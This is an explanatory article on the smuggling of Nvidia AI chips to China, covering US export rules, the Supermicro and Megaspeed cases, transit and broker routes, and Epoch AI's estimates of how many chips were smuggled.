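# Smuggling of AI chips to China and its effect on US and allied supply

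## What are AI chips, and which sales to China are illegal?

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading ones. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful of them to China, but large numbers have arrived there without one. Prosecutors and journalists have described front companies, server makers, cloud firms and brokers moving chips worth billions of dollars, although courts have not yet tried most of these allegations. In late 2025 and early 2026, American and allied buyers were waiting for the same kind of chips, so smuggling to China also raises a question about American and allied supply.

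An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers. To train one, a computer feeds it text or images, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. Almost all of the work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does these calculations a few at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working at the same time. Using a finished model to answer a user's question, called inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic.

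The largest models need far more computing power than one chip can supply, so companies connect thousands of chips together. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the computing power used in the leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An H200, one of Nvidia's older chips, sold online in the United States for roughly $30,000 to $34,000 when the study appeared in March 2026. A hundred thousand of them would cost about $3 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. IFP estimates that two million would roughly match the computing power of one company the size of OpenAI.

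### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the B200, a chip from its Blackwell generation, but owns no chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer with almost 90 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, makes the logic wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the computing part. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the computing part and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. The memory maker ships the stacks to be joined to the computing part in a step called advanced packaging, which relies on TSMC's own technology for nearly all the leading American AI chips. Up to this point, the manufacturers handling the chip know exactly what it is and whose it is. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging is enough to delay the finished product.

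Nvidia then sells the chip, usually on a board with several others, to a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus. The server maker adds ordinary processors, cooling and network links, and has custody until it ships the complete machine. Its customer may be an AI company that keeps the server, a distributor that resells it, or a cloud firm that installs it in a data centre and rents out its use. The cloud firm's users can be in another country and never have custody of the hardware.

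Nvidia often loses track of a chip once the server maker takes delivery, though it sometimes checks further down the supply chain and has sent staff to inspect an unusually large installation. The US government is no better able to track chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that US controls rely on an ability to check who is using a chip after its sale, and to notice when it moves through a third country, but do not themselves provide that ability.

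### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count can mislead, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how much computing power smugglers have taken to China, measures that power in dense 8-bit operations per second. This is the number of calculations a chip can do each second on numbers eight binary digits long, not counting any speedup from skipping zeros.

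Suppose a buyer orders 600 H100s and 400 B200s. Epoch AI converts a batch of about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, into about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The order then comes to 600 + (400 × 2.5), or 1,600 H100-equivalents. IFP's figures imply that a B200 has the processing power of about 2.3 H200s. An H200 does the same arithmetic as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so at this ratio the order comes to about 1,520. The gap is 5 per cent, and would be nearer 10 per cent if the whole order were B200s, so estimates can differ even when they agree on the number of chips. Older chips count as less than one H100 each; in one case Epoch AI counts 400 A100s, from the generation before the H100, as only 126 H100-equivalents.

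The unit also leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for the H20. Nvidia designed this chip to comply with an earlier version of the US rules, with weak arithmetic but fast memory. Epoch AI counts the H20s that China imported before April 2025, worth almost $18 billion, as around 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $80,000 per unit, compared with roughly $18,000 in the batch with the B200s. Chinese firms paid so much partly because they couldn't legally buy anything better. But in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee in favour of tighter controls, Feith (2026) stresses that the H20's memory makes it useful for deploying models at large scale. A unit based only on arithmetic doesn't count this advantage.

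### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted advanced chips as a class in October 2022. Its rule required a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance thresholds. One threshold limited the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, and sold those to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped that threshold and tightened the others, so both products needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new thresholds.

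These rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends them to chips made abroad with American technology. Selling a Taiwan-made B200 from Singapore to Shenzhen therefore requires the bureau's permission, even if the chip has never been in the United States.

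In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, but in July it allowed sales again. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, so the trade did not resume.

It is unclear whether selling B200s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in, say, autumn 2025 broke the law. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that incorporated the existing limits on sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and did not formally replace it. Feith argues that this apparently let Chinese-owned firms in Malaysia or Singapore buy servers full of Blackwell chips for months, until BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. But BIS wrote in a January 2026 rule that it was maintaining a policy of refusing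 licences to these firms, which suggests the limits may not have lapsed.

That January document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also opened a legal route for the H200. Until then the bureau had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant could show a strong reason for approval. Since 15 January 2026 it has judged them case by case, on conditions that include protecting supply to American customers. Eligibility depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Eligible chips must score below 21,000. The older-generation H100 and H200 each score just under 16,000, within the limit, while the newer-generation B200 scores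 about 36,000.

Few of the newly eligible chips reached China at first. The head of BIS told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then China was running its own case-by-case import licensing, under which ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). House records show that between December 2025 and May 2026 the US granted licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

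The latest change, as of early December 2026, is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. (It uses the term "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" in such documents.) The rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule and adds two licence requirements that bear on smuggling. The first covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that they will be sent on elsewhere. American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The second covers, for the first time, large-scale rental of chips to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. The Commerce Department issued the rule as an interim final rule, which let it skip much of the usual rulemaking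 process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Public comment is open until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

### Smuggling, licensed sale, remote access and resale

News reports about "Nvidia chips in China" can refer to any of four activities, and the law treats each differently.

Smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into China in breach of export controls. For example, a front company smuggles a B200 if it buys the chip for a data centre in Malaysia and then sends it to Shenzhen without a licence. An unlicensed sale to a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia may also break American law, but if the chip stays in Malaysia, it should not be counted as smuggled into China.

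The same kind of hardware can reach China legally through a licensed sale. For an H200, this now requires an export license from Washington and an import license from Beijing. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the relaxed US policy applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to send an H200 to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

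Remote access means renting the use of chips in another country over the internet, without importing them. A Chinese company can train a model on B200s in Johor while the chips stay where the exporter said they would be. This was generally lawful for most of the period since 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. Since 19 November 2026, a licence has been required when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Each H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of the leading laboratories.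 The rule does not cover smaller rentals or the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The legality of the older arrangements is disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of the bureau's assertions about past deployments as contestable.

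Resale inside China is the last of the four. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal under Chinese law, so a dealer in Shenzhen can sell them to a university or a start-up. US law does require a licence for a transfer within China, and BIS would presumptively refuse one, but a dealer with no business abroad has little reason to comply. This is why sellers advertise fairly openly and reporters can interview them, and why the Chinese market offers a second way to estimate how many chips have come in. Adding resales to the number of chips smuggled would count the same chips twice, because resale only moves a chip from one Chinese owner to another.

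### Diversion and displacement

Diversion and displacement are different, but officials and experts use one of the two words for both ideas. Diversion is the rerouting of chips from their declared buyer or destination towards China. It usually comes before smuggling, but a rerouted chip may stop before it reaches China. Displacement occurs when American or allied buyers lose chips because someone else obtained the chips or the capacity to make them.

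BIS has used "diversion" in both senses within a single year. Its November 2026 rule refers to countries with a high risk of "diversion", meaning that chips sent there may go on to China. Its January rule requires exporters to certify that production for China will not "divert" foundry capacity from American customers, which is displacement. IFP's study uses the second sense throughout, defining a diversion as a case in which Chinese orders delay American ones or use up manufacturing capacity that would have served them. Epoch AI uses the first. A reader comparing IFP's figures with Epoch AI's could easily think that rerouted chips were chips that American buyers lost.

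Displacement and diversion can each happen without the other. If Nvidia makes H200s for a licensed Chinese customer using memory that would otherwise have gone into B200s for an American one, the sale displaces American supply even though every chip goes to its declared destination. Diversion occurs if a broker in Singapore buys H200s that had sat unsold in a warehouse and secretly ships them to China, but perhaps no American or allied buyer has lost anything.

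## How do restricted chips reach China?

Most of the chips in the public cases were first sold in an ordinary sale. Nvidia supplied a server maker, which sold a finished server to a customer outside China that claimed to be buying it for its own use. According to prosecutors and investigators, someone then sent the server on to China without a licence. The cases show four main ways of doing this, which overlap. For example, a front company may ship through a transit country, and a small broker may set up its own front company.

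| Route | Who buys | What the buyer declares | Where custody is lost | Who ends up with the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker to front company | A firm in South-East Asia acting for others | That it will use the servers itself | After delivery to the firm | Customers in China, through brokers |
| Cloud firm abroad | A company that rents out computing power | That the chips are for its data centres | Between import and installation | Disputed: the chips may be in storage, in use abroad or in China |
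| Transshipment | A trader in a transit country | A destination other than China | When the goods leave the transit country | Importers in Hong Kong and mainland China |
| Small broker | A shell company or a borrowed name | A false business or a false end user | At the first export, or soon after | Chinese companies, dealers and institutions |

The evidence for these routes varies in strength. In the largest American case, one defendant has pleaded guilty and another is awaiting trial. This section describes the smaller American cases as prosecutors alleged them. Most public information about Megaspeed, a cloud firm in Singapore, comes from journalists, although prosecutors brought the company into the largest case on 8 December 2026.

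### The Supermicro case

Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to divert its servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and led its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The prosecutors' account, in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, refers to Supermicro only as a US manufacturer and to its customer as "Company-1".

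Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at Company-1, a firm based in South-East Asia, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro had to approve each allocation internally, so the defendants and the executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repackage the servers to hide what they were and send them to China. Neither Supermicro nor the defendants had a licence to export the servers to China.

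Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which would be about a fifth of those purchases. In March, prosecutors put a value only on the shipments from those weeks. Later accounts of the case often describe the full $2.5 billion as diverted, which may turn out to be roughly right because prosecutors allege that the scheme as a whole moved "massive quantities".

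According to the indictment, the defendants hid the servers' absence by placing thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines, where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Supermicro's own auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were later in a warehouse when the US Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases, and surveillance cameras had filmed Sun and another broker preparing them. If the allegation is true, seeing the right number of machines with the right labels is weak evidence that the real servers are there, which matters for the inventory checks at Megaspeed described below.

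Of the three defendants, Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains a fugitive. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reported that Sun entered his plea in Manhattan on 8 October. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), he admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea is good evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't prove Liaw's guilt or show how many servers reached China.

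### The charges of December 2026

On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, and announced it in the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new indictment keeps Liaw and Chang as defendants and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. Prosecutors now allege that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

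The indictment alleges that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors say his own companies placed the orders, hiding the real buyers. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The alleged customers include a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

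Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives a more detailed sequence. The site used AI tools to produce this digest of the indictment and Associated Press reports, so its details call for some caution. Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, which stopped the firm from buying. Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao, asking Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf and telling Sun by text that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July, a month after Nvidia also stopped sales to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly invited Shao to order another 256 servers.

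Supermicro says that it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025 and that "three rogue individuals" subverted its compliance process. Prosecutors have not charged the company, and its defence is consistent with their account. Such a block applies to a named customer, and prosecutors allege that one of the company's most senior people responded by finding another name to put on the order. The criminal case may not establish whether anyone else at Supermicro should have noticed.

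Shao faces up to 30 years in prison on three conspiracy counts, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026). He is a fugitive, and the Associated Press reported that he is believed to be in China, so an American court may never test the allegations against him. The evidence is most likely to come out at Liaw's trial. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and it would be wrong to assume that the firm is Company-1. Megaspeed appears in the December charges as one of the parties for whom the defendants procured servers.

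### Megaspeed and the missing inventory

Cloud firms need many chips, which gives them a plausible reason to place large orders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, cites reports by Bloomberg and *The New York Times* that one such firm, Megaspeed, was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. The best available count of the chips, from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, is more than 136,000 since 2023.

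Investigators and reporters have had trouble matching Megaspeed's imports to working data centres. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found it was 50,000 short. If the figures cover the same purchases, Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 of at least 136,000 processors. The imports cost about $34,000 a chip on average, so the uncounted chips would be worth around $1.7 billion.

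On the public evidence, the 50,000 is best read as the number of chips whose location outsiders could not confirm. An unknown number of them may have been smuggled to China, but large data centres take months to build, and a company that buys hardware early may keep it in boxes. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, although it did not say how many chips it had found. Bloomberg's reporting casts some doubt on these checks. Nvidia had told the US government that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

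Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, that November. The GB300 is of the same Blackwell generation as the B200. An Nvidia spokesman has said that the Commerce Department allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but 17,544 chips seems too many to be spare parts. Server makers may have delivered on orders that predated the ban, or supplied machines through another firm. The import records alone don't show which explanation is right.

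Even chips that stayed in Malaysia may present a legal problem, because the limits on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries depend on who owns the buyer. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If the firm is independent of Chinese owners, it could lawfully have rented chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers for most of this period, so having such customers is not evidence of smuggling.

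American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in November 2026 they confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore is also investigating, and in 2025 it detained Alice Huang, who led the company until that year. The Straits Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the December indictment refers to her only as "Owner-1". She is not a defendant. Malaysia is investigating too. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers.

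Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and describes its business as "legitimate and lawful". On 12 November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and took export control laws seriously, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its processors and to verify its compliance independently. It did not immediately respond to the December indictment. A census could settle much of the argument if outsiders can check serial numbers against sales records and see the machines running. Simply counting boxes would probably not be enough, given the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

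### Transit countries

Transshipment means sending goods to their destination through another country. It is a normal part of trade, and South-East Asia's ports handle a great deal of it. It becomes smuggling when an exporter sends chips to China without a licence and declares the transit country, or another permitted place, as their destination. The Supermicro defendants allegedly did this on a large scale, and other cases involve the same method with much smaller consignments.

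C4ADS searched South-East Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of a single server. The Supermicro indictment describes $510 million of servers shipped within a few weeks, 38 times the value of all 50 shipments. Trade data reveals only shipments whose customs records describe the goods accurately enough to recognise, so it misses smugglers who misdescribe the goods or conceal the last leg of the journey.

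Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers containing $12 million worth of advanced chips and suspect that a smuggling network was using the country as a transit hub, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The seizure alone does not prove that the chips were going to China, which the investigation still has to establish.

Not all of the transit countries are in South-East Asia. Taiwan has indicted nine people over exports of B300s, a stronger version of the B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, described Taiwanese indictments in which the accused sent 64 servers through Japan. Eight got through, and the authorities intercepted the other 56 because of problems with the documents. In all,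 74 servers allegedly reached China, so most must have taken another route. Taiwan and Japan are both close partners of the United States with capable customs services, and the smugglers may have chosen this route because a shipment between the two attracts less suspicion than one to a known transit hub.

### Small brokers

The remaining American cases involve people with no significant chip business. In Florida, prosecutors alleged that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used a fake property company in Tampa to buy Nvidia processors (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The company allegedly shipped 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

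In this case the buyer's declaration was false from the start, because the property company had no use for the chips. Custody was lost as soon as the chips left the United States. The seller could in principle have discovered the false declaration by asking why a property company needed hundreds of AI processors, whereas a co-founder of the manufacturer vouched for Company-1's orders.

A second group allegedly attempted a much larger purchase, but failed. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English are charged with conspiring to buy controlled chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Gerut took the following details from court records. The three allegedly began working together in May 2023. That October, English ordered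 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for China. The group allegedly presented false certificates and Thai buyers who did not intend to keep the machines. The supplier's compliance controls stopped the sale, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

The court file includes messages in which the group discussed its business openly. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch for new partners that mentioned buyers in China and called the trade "lucrative". Within half an hour, Zheng told him to remove all references to China because they would attract the US government's attention. Prosecutors will presumably use the exchange to show that the men knew the law. When Gerut's article appeared in May 2026, the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

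Failed orders like this one make it harder to measure smuggling from court cases. The Zheng group's attempted order was worth $170 million, about a hundred times the value of the university purchases described below, but apparently none of the chips reached China. Cases also become public years after the events, and the brokers who are caught may be the careless ones.

### The buyers and dealers in China

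Court papers seldom identify who ends up using the chips. To identify some of these users, C4ADS searched Chinese government procurement records from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 for restricted American chips. Public institutions in China publish many of their tenders and contracts, which list the equipment and often the supplier. The researchers counted only chips explicitly mentioned in a document, then used corporate records to trace the buyers' and suppliers' ties to the state and the defence industry.

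C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million renminbi (about $1.7 million). The buyers were universities and research institutions in cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Kunming and Changchun. The chips were usually a small part of a contract covering many products, and the suppliers were often regional dealers with no established authorisation to sell Nvidia's products. In one example, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Its supplier belonged to Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate linked to the Chinese state, and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

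Some of the examples are weaker than that one. Shanghai Maritime University's document was a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, and the contract had not yet been awarded. An award at Peking University's health science centre was for networking equipment, storage and a Huawei server. A sale in 2025 does not by itself show that the chip entered China illegally. The A100 was legal to export there until October 2022 and the A800 until a year later, so a dealer could be selling old stock or second-hand hardware. A contract for an H100 or a B200 would be much stronger evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia could never freely sell either chip to China after the first US controls took effect.

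With those reservations, the 56 chips show that public institutions in several parts of China could still buy restricted hardware through ordinary procurement more than three years after the first controls, and were willing to put the purchases in writing. The sample can't be used to estimate a market share or a national total, because private companies do not publish their purchases, and a firm training large models would need thousands of chips where these institutions bought a handful. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. That must be correct, but the size of the gap can't be estimated from this sample, even roughly.

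The dealers in these contracts belong to China's open resale market. A smuggler only needs to get the hardware across the border and sell it to a dealer. The dealer can then split up the shipment, combine the chips with ordinary equipment, and sell them to customers who would never deal with a smuggler. Several companies may stand between the university that signs a contract and the front company that first bought the hardware.

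Scarcity should push the price Chinese buyers pay well above the American price. Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry monitors grey markets for semiconductors, told Gerut that export controls had created an artificial scarcity and that "the money is just too good". Kelly's draft message allegedly promised millions of dollars in profit per order. On an order the size of English's, however, a $5 million profit would be a margin of only 3 per cent. Broker profits are therefore a poor guide to the full premium, which also has to cover payments to the front company, the shippers and the dealer.

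Prices in the smuggling cases do not settle the matter either. The 56 chips in the C4ADS sample cost about $30,000 each, close to the US price of an H200 in early 2026. The sample includes older, slower A100s, so some buyers probably paid well above the US price for comparable hardware. But the prices of chips bundled into large contracts may mean very little. Morales valued the B300 servers in the Taiwanese case much higher, at $4 million to $5 million each. A standard B300 server has eight processors, so this would be at least $500,000 per processor, about eleven times the declared value of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported. Either these "servers" were much larger systems, such as full racks, or the valuation needs checking.

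The premium also varies with the chip and the date. Buyers who can get H200s legally will pay less for smuggled ones, but they have no legal way to get Blackwell chips. Nvidia also says it provides no service or support for diverted systems. A university with four processors can manage without support, but the operator of a cluster with thousands should be willing to pay less without it, because parts fail there every week.

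### Nvidia's statements on diversion

Throughout 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected reports of large-scale smuggling. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said, and on another occasion he called such reports "tall tales". Jack Burnham, an analyst who favours stricter enforcement, quoted both remarks in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* and contrasted them with the charges prosecutors had brought against six men in three weeks. The first remark was too broad. If the June 2025 date for the Megaspeed ban is right and Huang made the remark later that year, Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, one of its largest customers in South-East Asia.

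Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed have been difficult to reconcile. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found nothing missing. It also said US officials had told it, in response to its enquiry, that it did not have to drop Megaspeed as a customer. It now says the ban had been in force since June. Both could be true if Nvidia had acted voluntarily, but little in the November statement suggested that it had. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, Nvidia's general counsel later told a White House official that the company had ended the business because of bad publicity around Alice Huang. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026.

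By May 2026 Nvidia was no longer denying that diversion happened, but it claimed that smuggled chips were not much use. A spokesperson told Gerut that the company's due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers and that unlawful diversion was "a recipe for failure" because such systems lacked support.

In early December 2026, Huang told Congress that Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips, and he promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. He also testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from his "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That description fits the Supermicro case fairly well, since Nvidia sold to Supermicro, Supermicro sold to Company-1, and the buyers in China were further down the chain. It fits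 Megaspeed less well, because Nvidia had made the firm an official partner, counted its chips for US officials and sent staff to look for them.

The superseding indictment came within days of that testimony. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the scheme, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. It has delayed its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission while it examines possible export control violations and reviews its earlier disclosures.

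## How many chips have been smuggled?

No government or company has published a count of the AI chips smuggled to China, so every total is an estimate. The most detailed is from Epoch AI, which in April 2026 put the total at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Researchers can estimate the size of an illegal trade in a few ways. They can add up the known cases and guess what fraction of the total those represent. They can count the sellers in the market where the goods end up and multiply by how much each one sells. If the goods are illegal on only one side of a border, researchers can also compare the two countries' customs records.

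Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from the known cases and from the sellers, then combined the results. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median and the interval come from these totals. The interval mostly reflects the researchers' judgement about the inputs, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll.

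### Adding up the alleged diversions

Epoch AI lists 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism, totaling about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The list excludes attempts known to have failed. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. The other ten range from an alleged diversion of 10,000 chips to a case involving a student with six chips.

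The best evidence is for smaller entries. Hao Global's 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China because of evidence from a plea deal, but they make up less than 1 per cent of the total. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors valued the servers at about $2.5 billion, and Epoch AI's count of 80,000 chips implies a price of about $31,000 each. Epoch AI assumes that half of these chips were B200s. If only a quarter were, the chips would amount to 110,000 H100-equivalents.

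Epoch AI then allows for some of these chips never having reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers did. The lower end comes from the March indictment, which alleges that Company-1 could not store or use everything it was buying and that "most of the servers" went to China. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips reached China. Nvidia's chief executive has told the US Senate that the company blacklisted Megaspeed because of suspicious activity, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026), but that falls short of evidence of diversion. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting in general is about 80 per cent accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent.

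A rough calculation using the middle of each range gives about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everyone else, or about 190,000 in all. Taking 80 per cent of this total leaves about 150,000 that probably arrived.

### The detection rate

Most of the uncertainty comes from the next step, estimating how much smuggling went undetected. If 150,000 H100-equivalents are known to have arrived and investigators detect 25 per cent of the trade, the true total is 150,000 ÷ 0.25, or 600,000. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the total is about 190,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion side gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

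Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25 per cent. Figures for other hidden offences influenced this estimate, including 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier transactions. The Supermicro case fits this reasoning, since prosecutors learned about shipments long after they had left. But chip brokers in Shenzhen have little in common with tax evaders, and nobody has measured a detection rate for chips.

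Epoch AI also gives two different upper ends for its range. The main text has 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote has 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 per cent. The footnote is probably closer to what the model used. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples, its median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. That gives 24.5 per cent for a range of 10 to 60 per cent, and 28 per cent for 10 to 80 per cent. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate. With 150,000 chips known to have arrived, a rate of 60 per cent implies a total of 250,000, while 80 per cent implies 190,000.

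A detection rate of 25 per cent would mean that about 450,000 H100-equivalents had reached China by April 2026 without appearing in any public case, more than three times Epoch AI's entire Supermicro entry. Either several very large schemes or a great many small ones would have to have remained hidden. Some would already have been under investigation, since years can pass between a smuggler's first shipment and an indictment.

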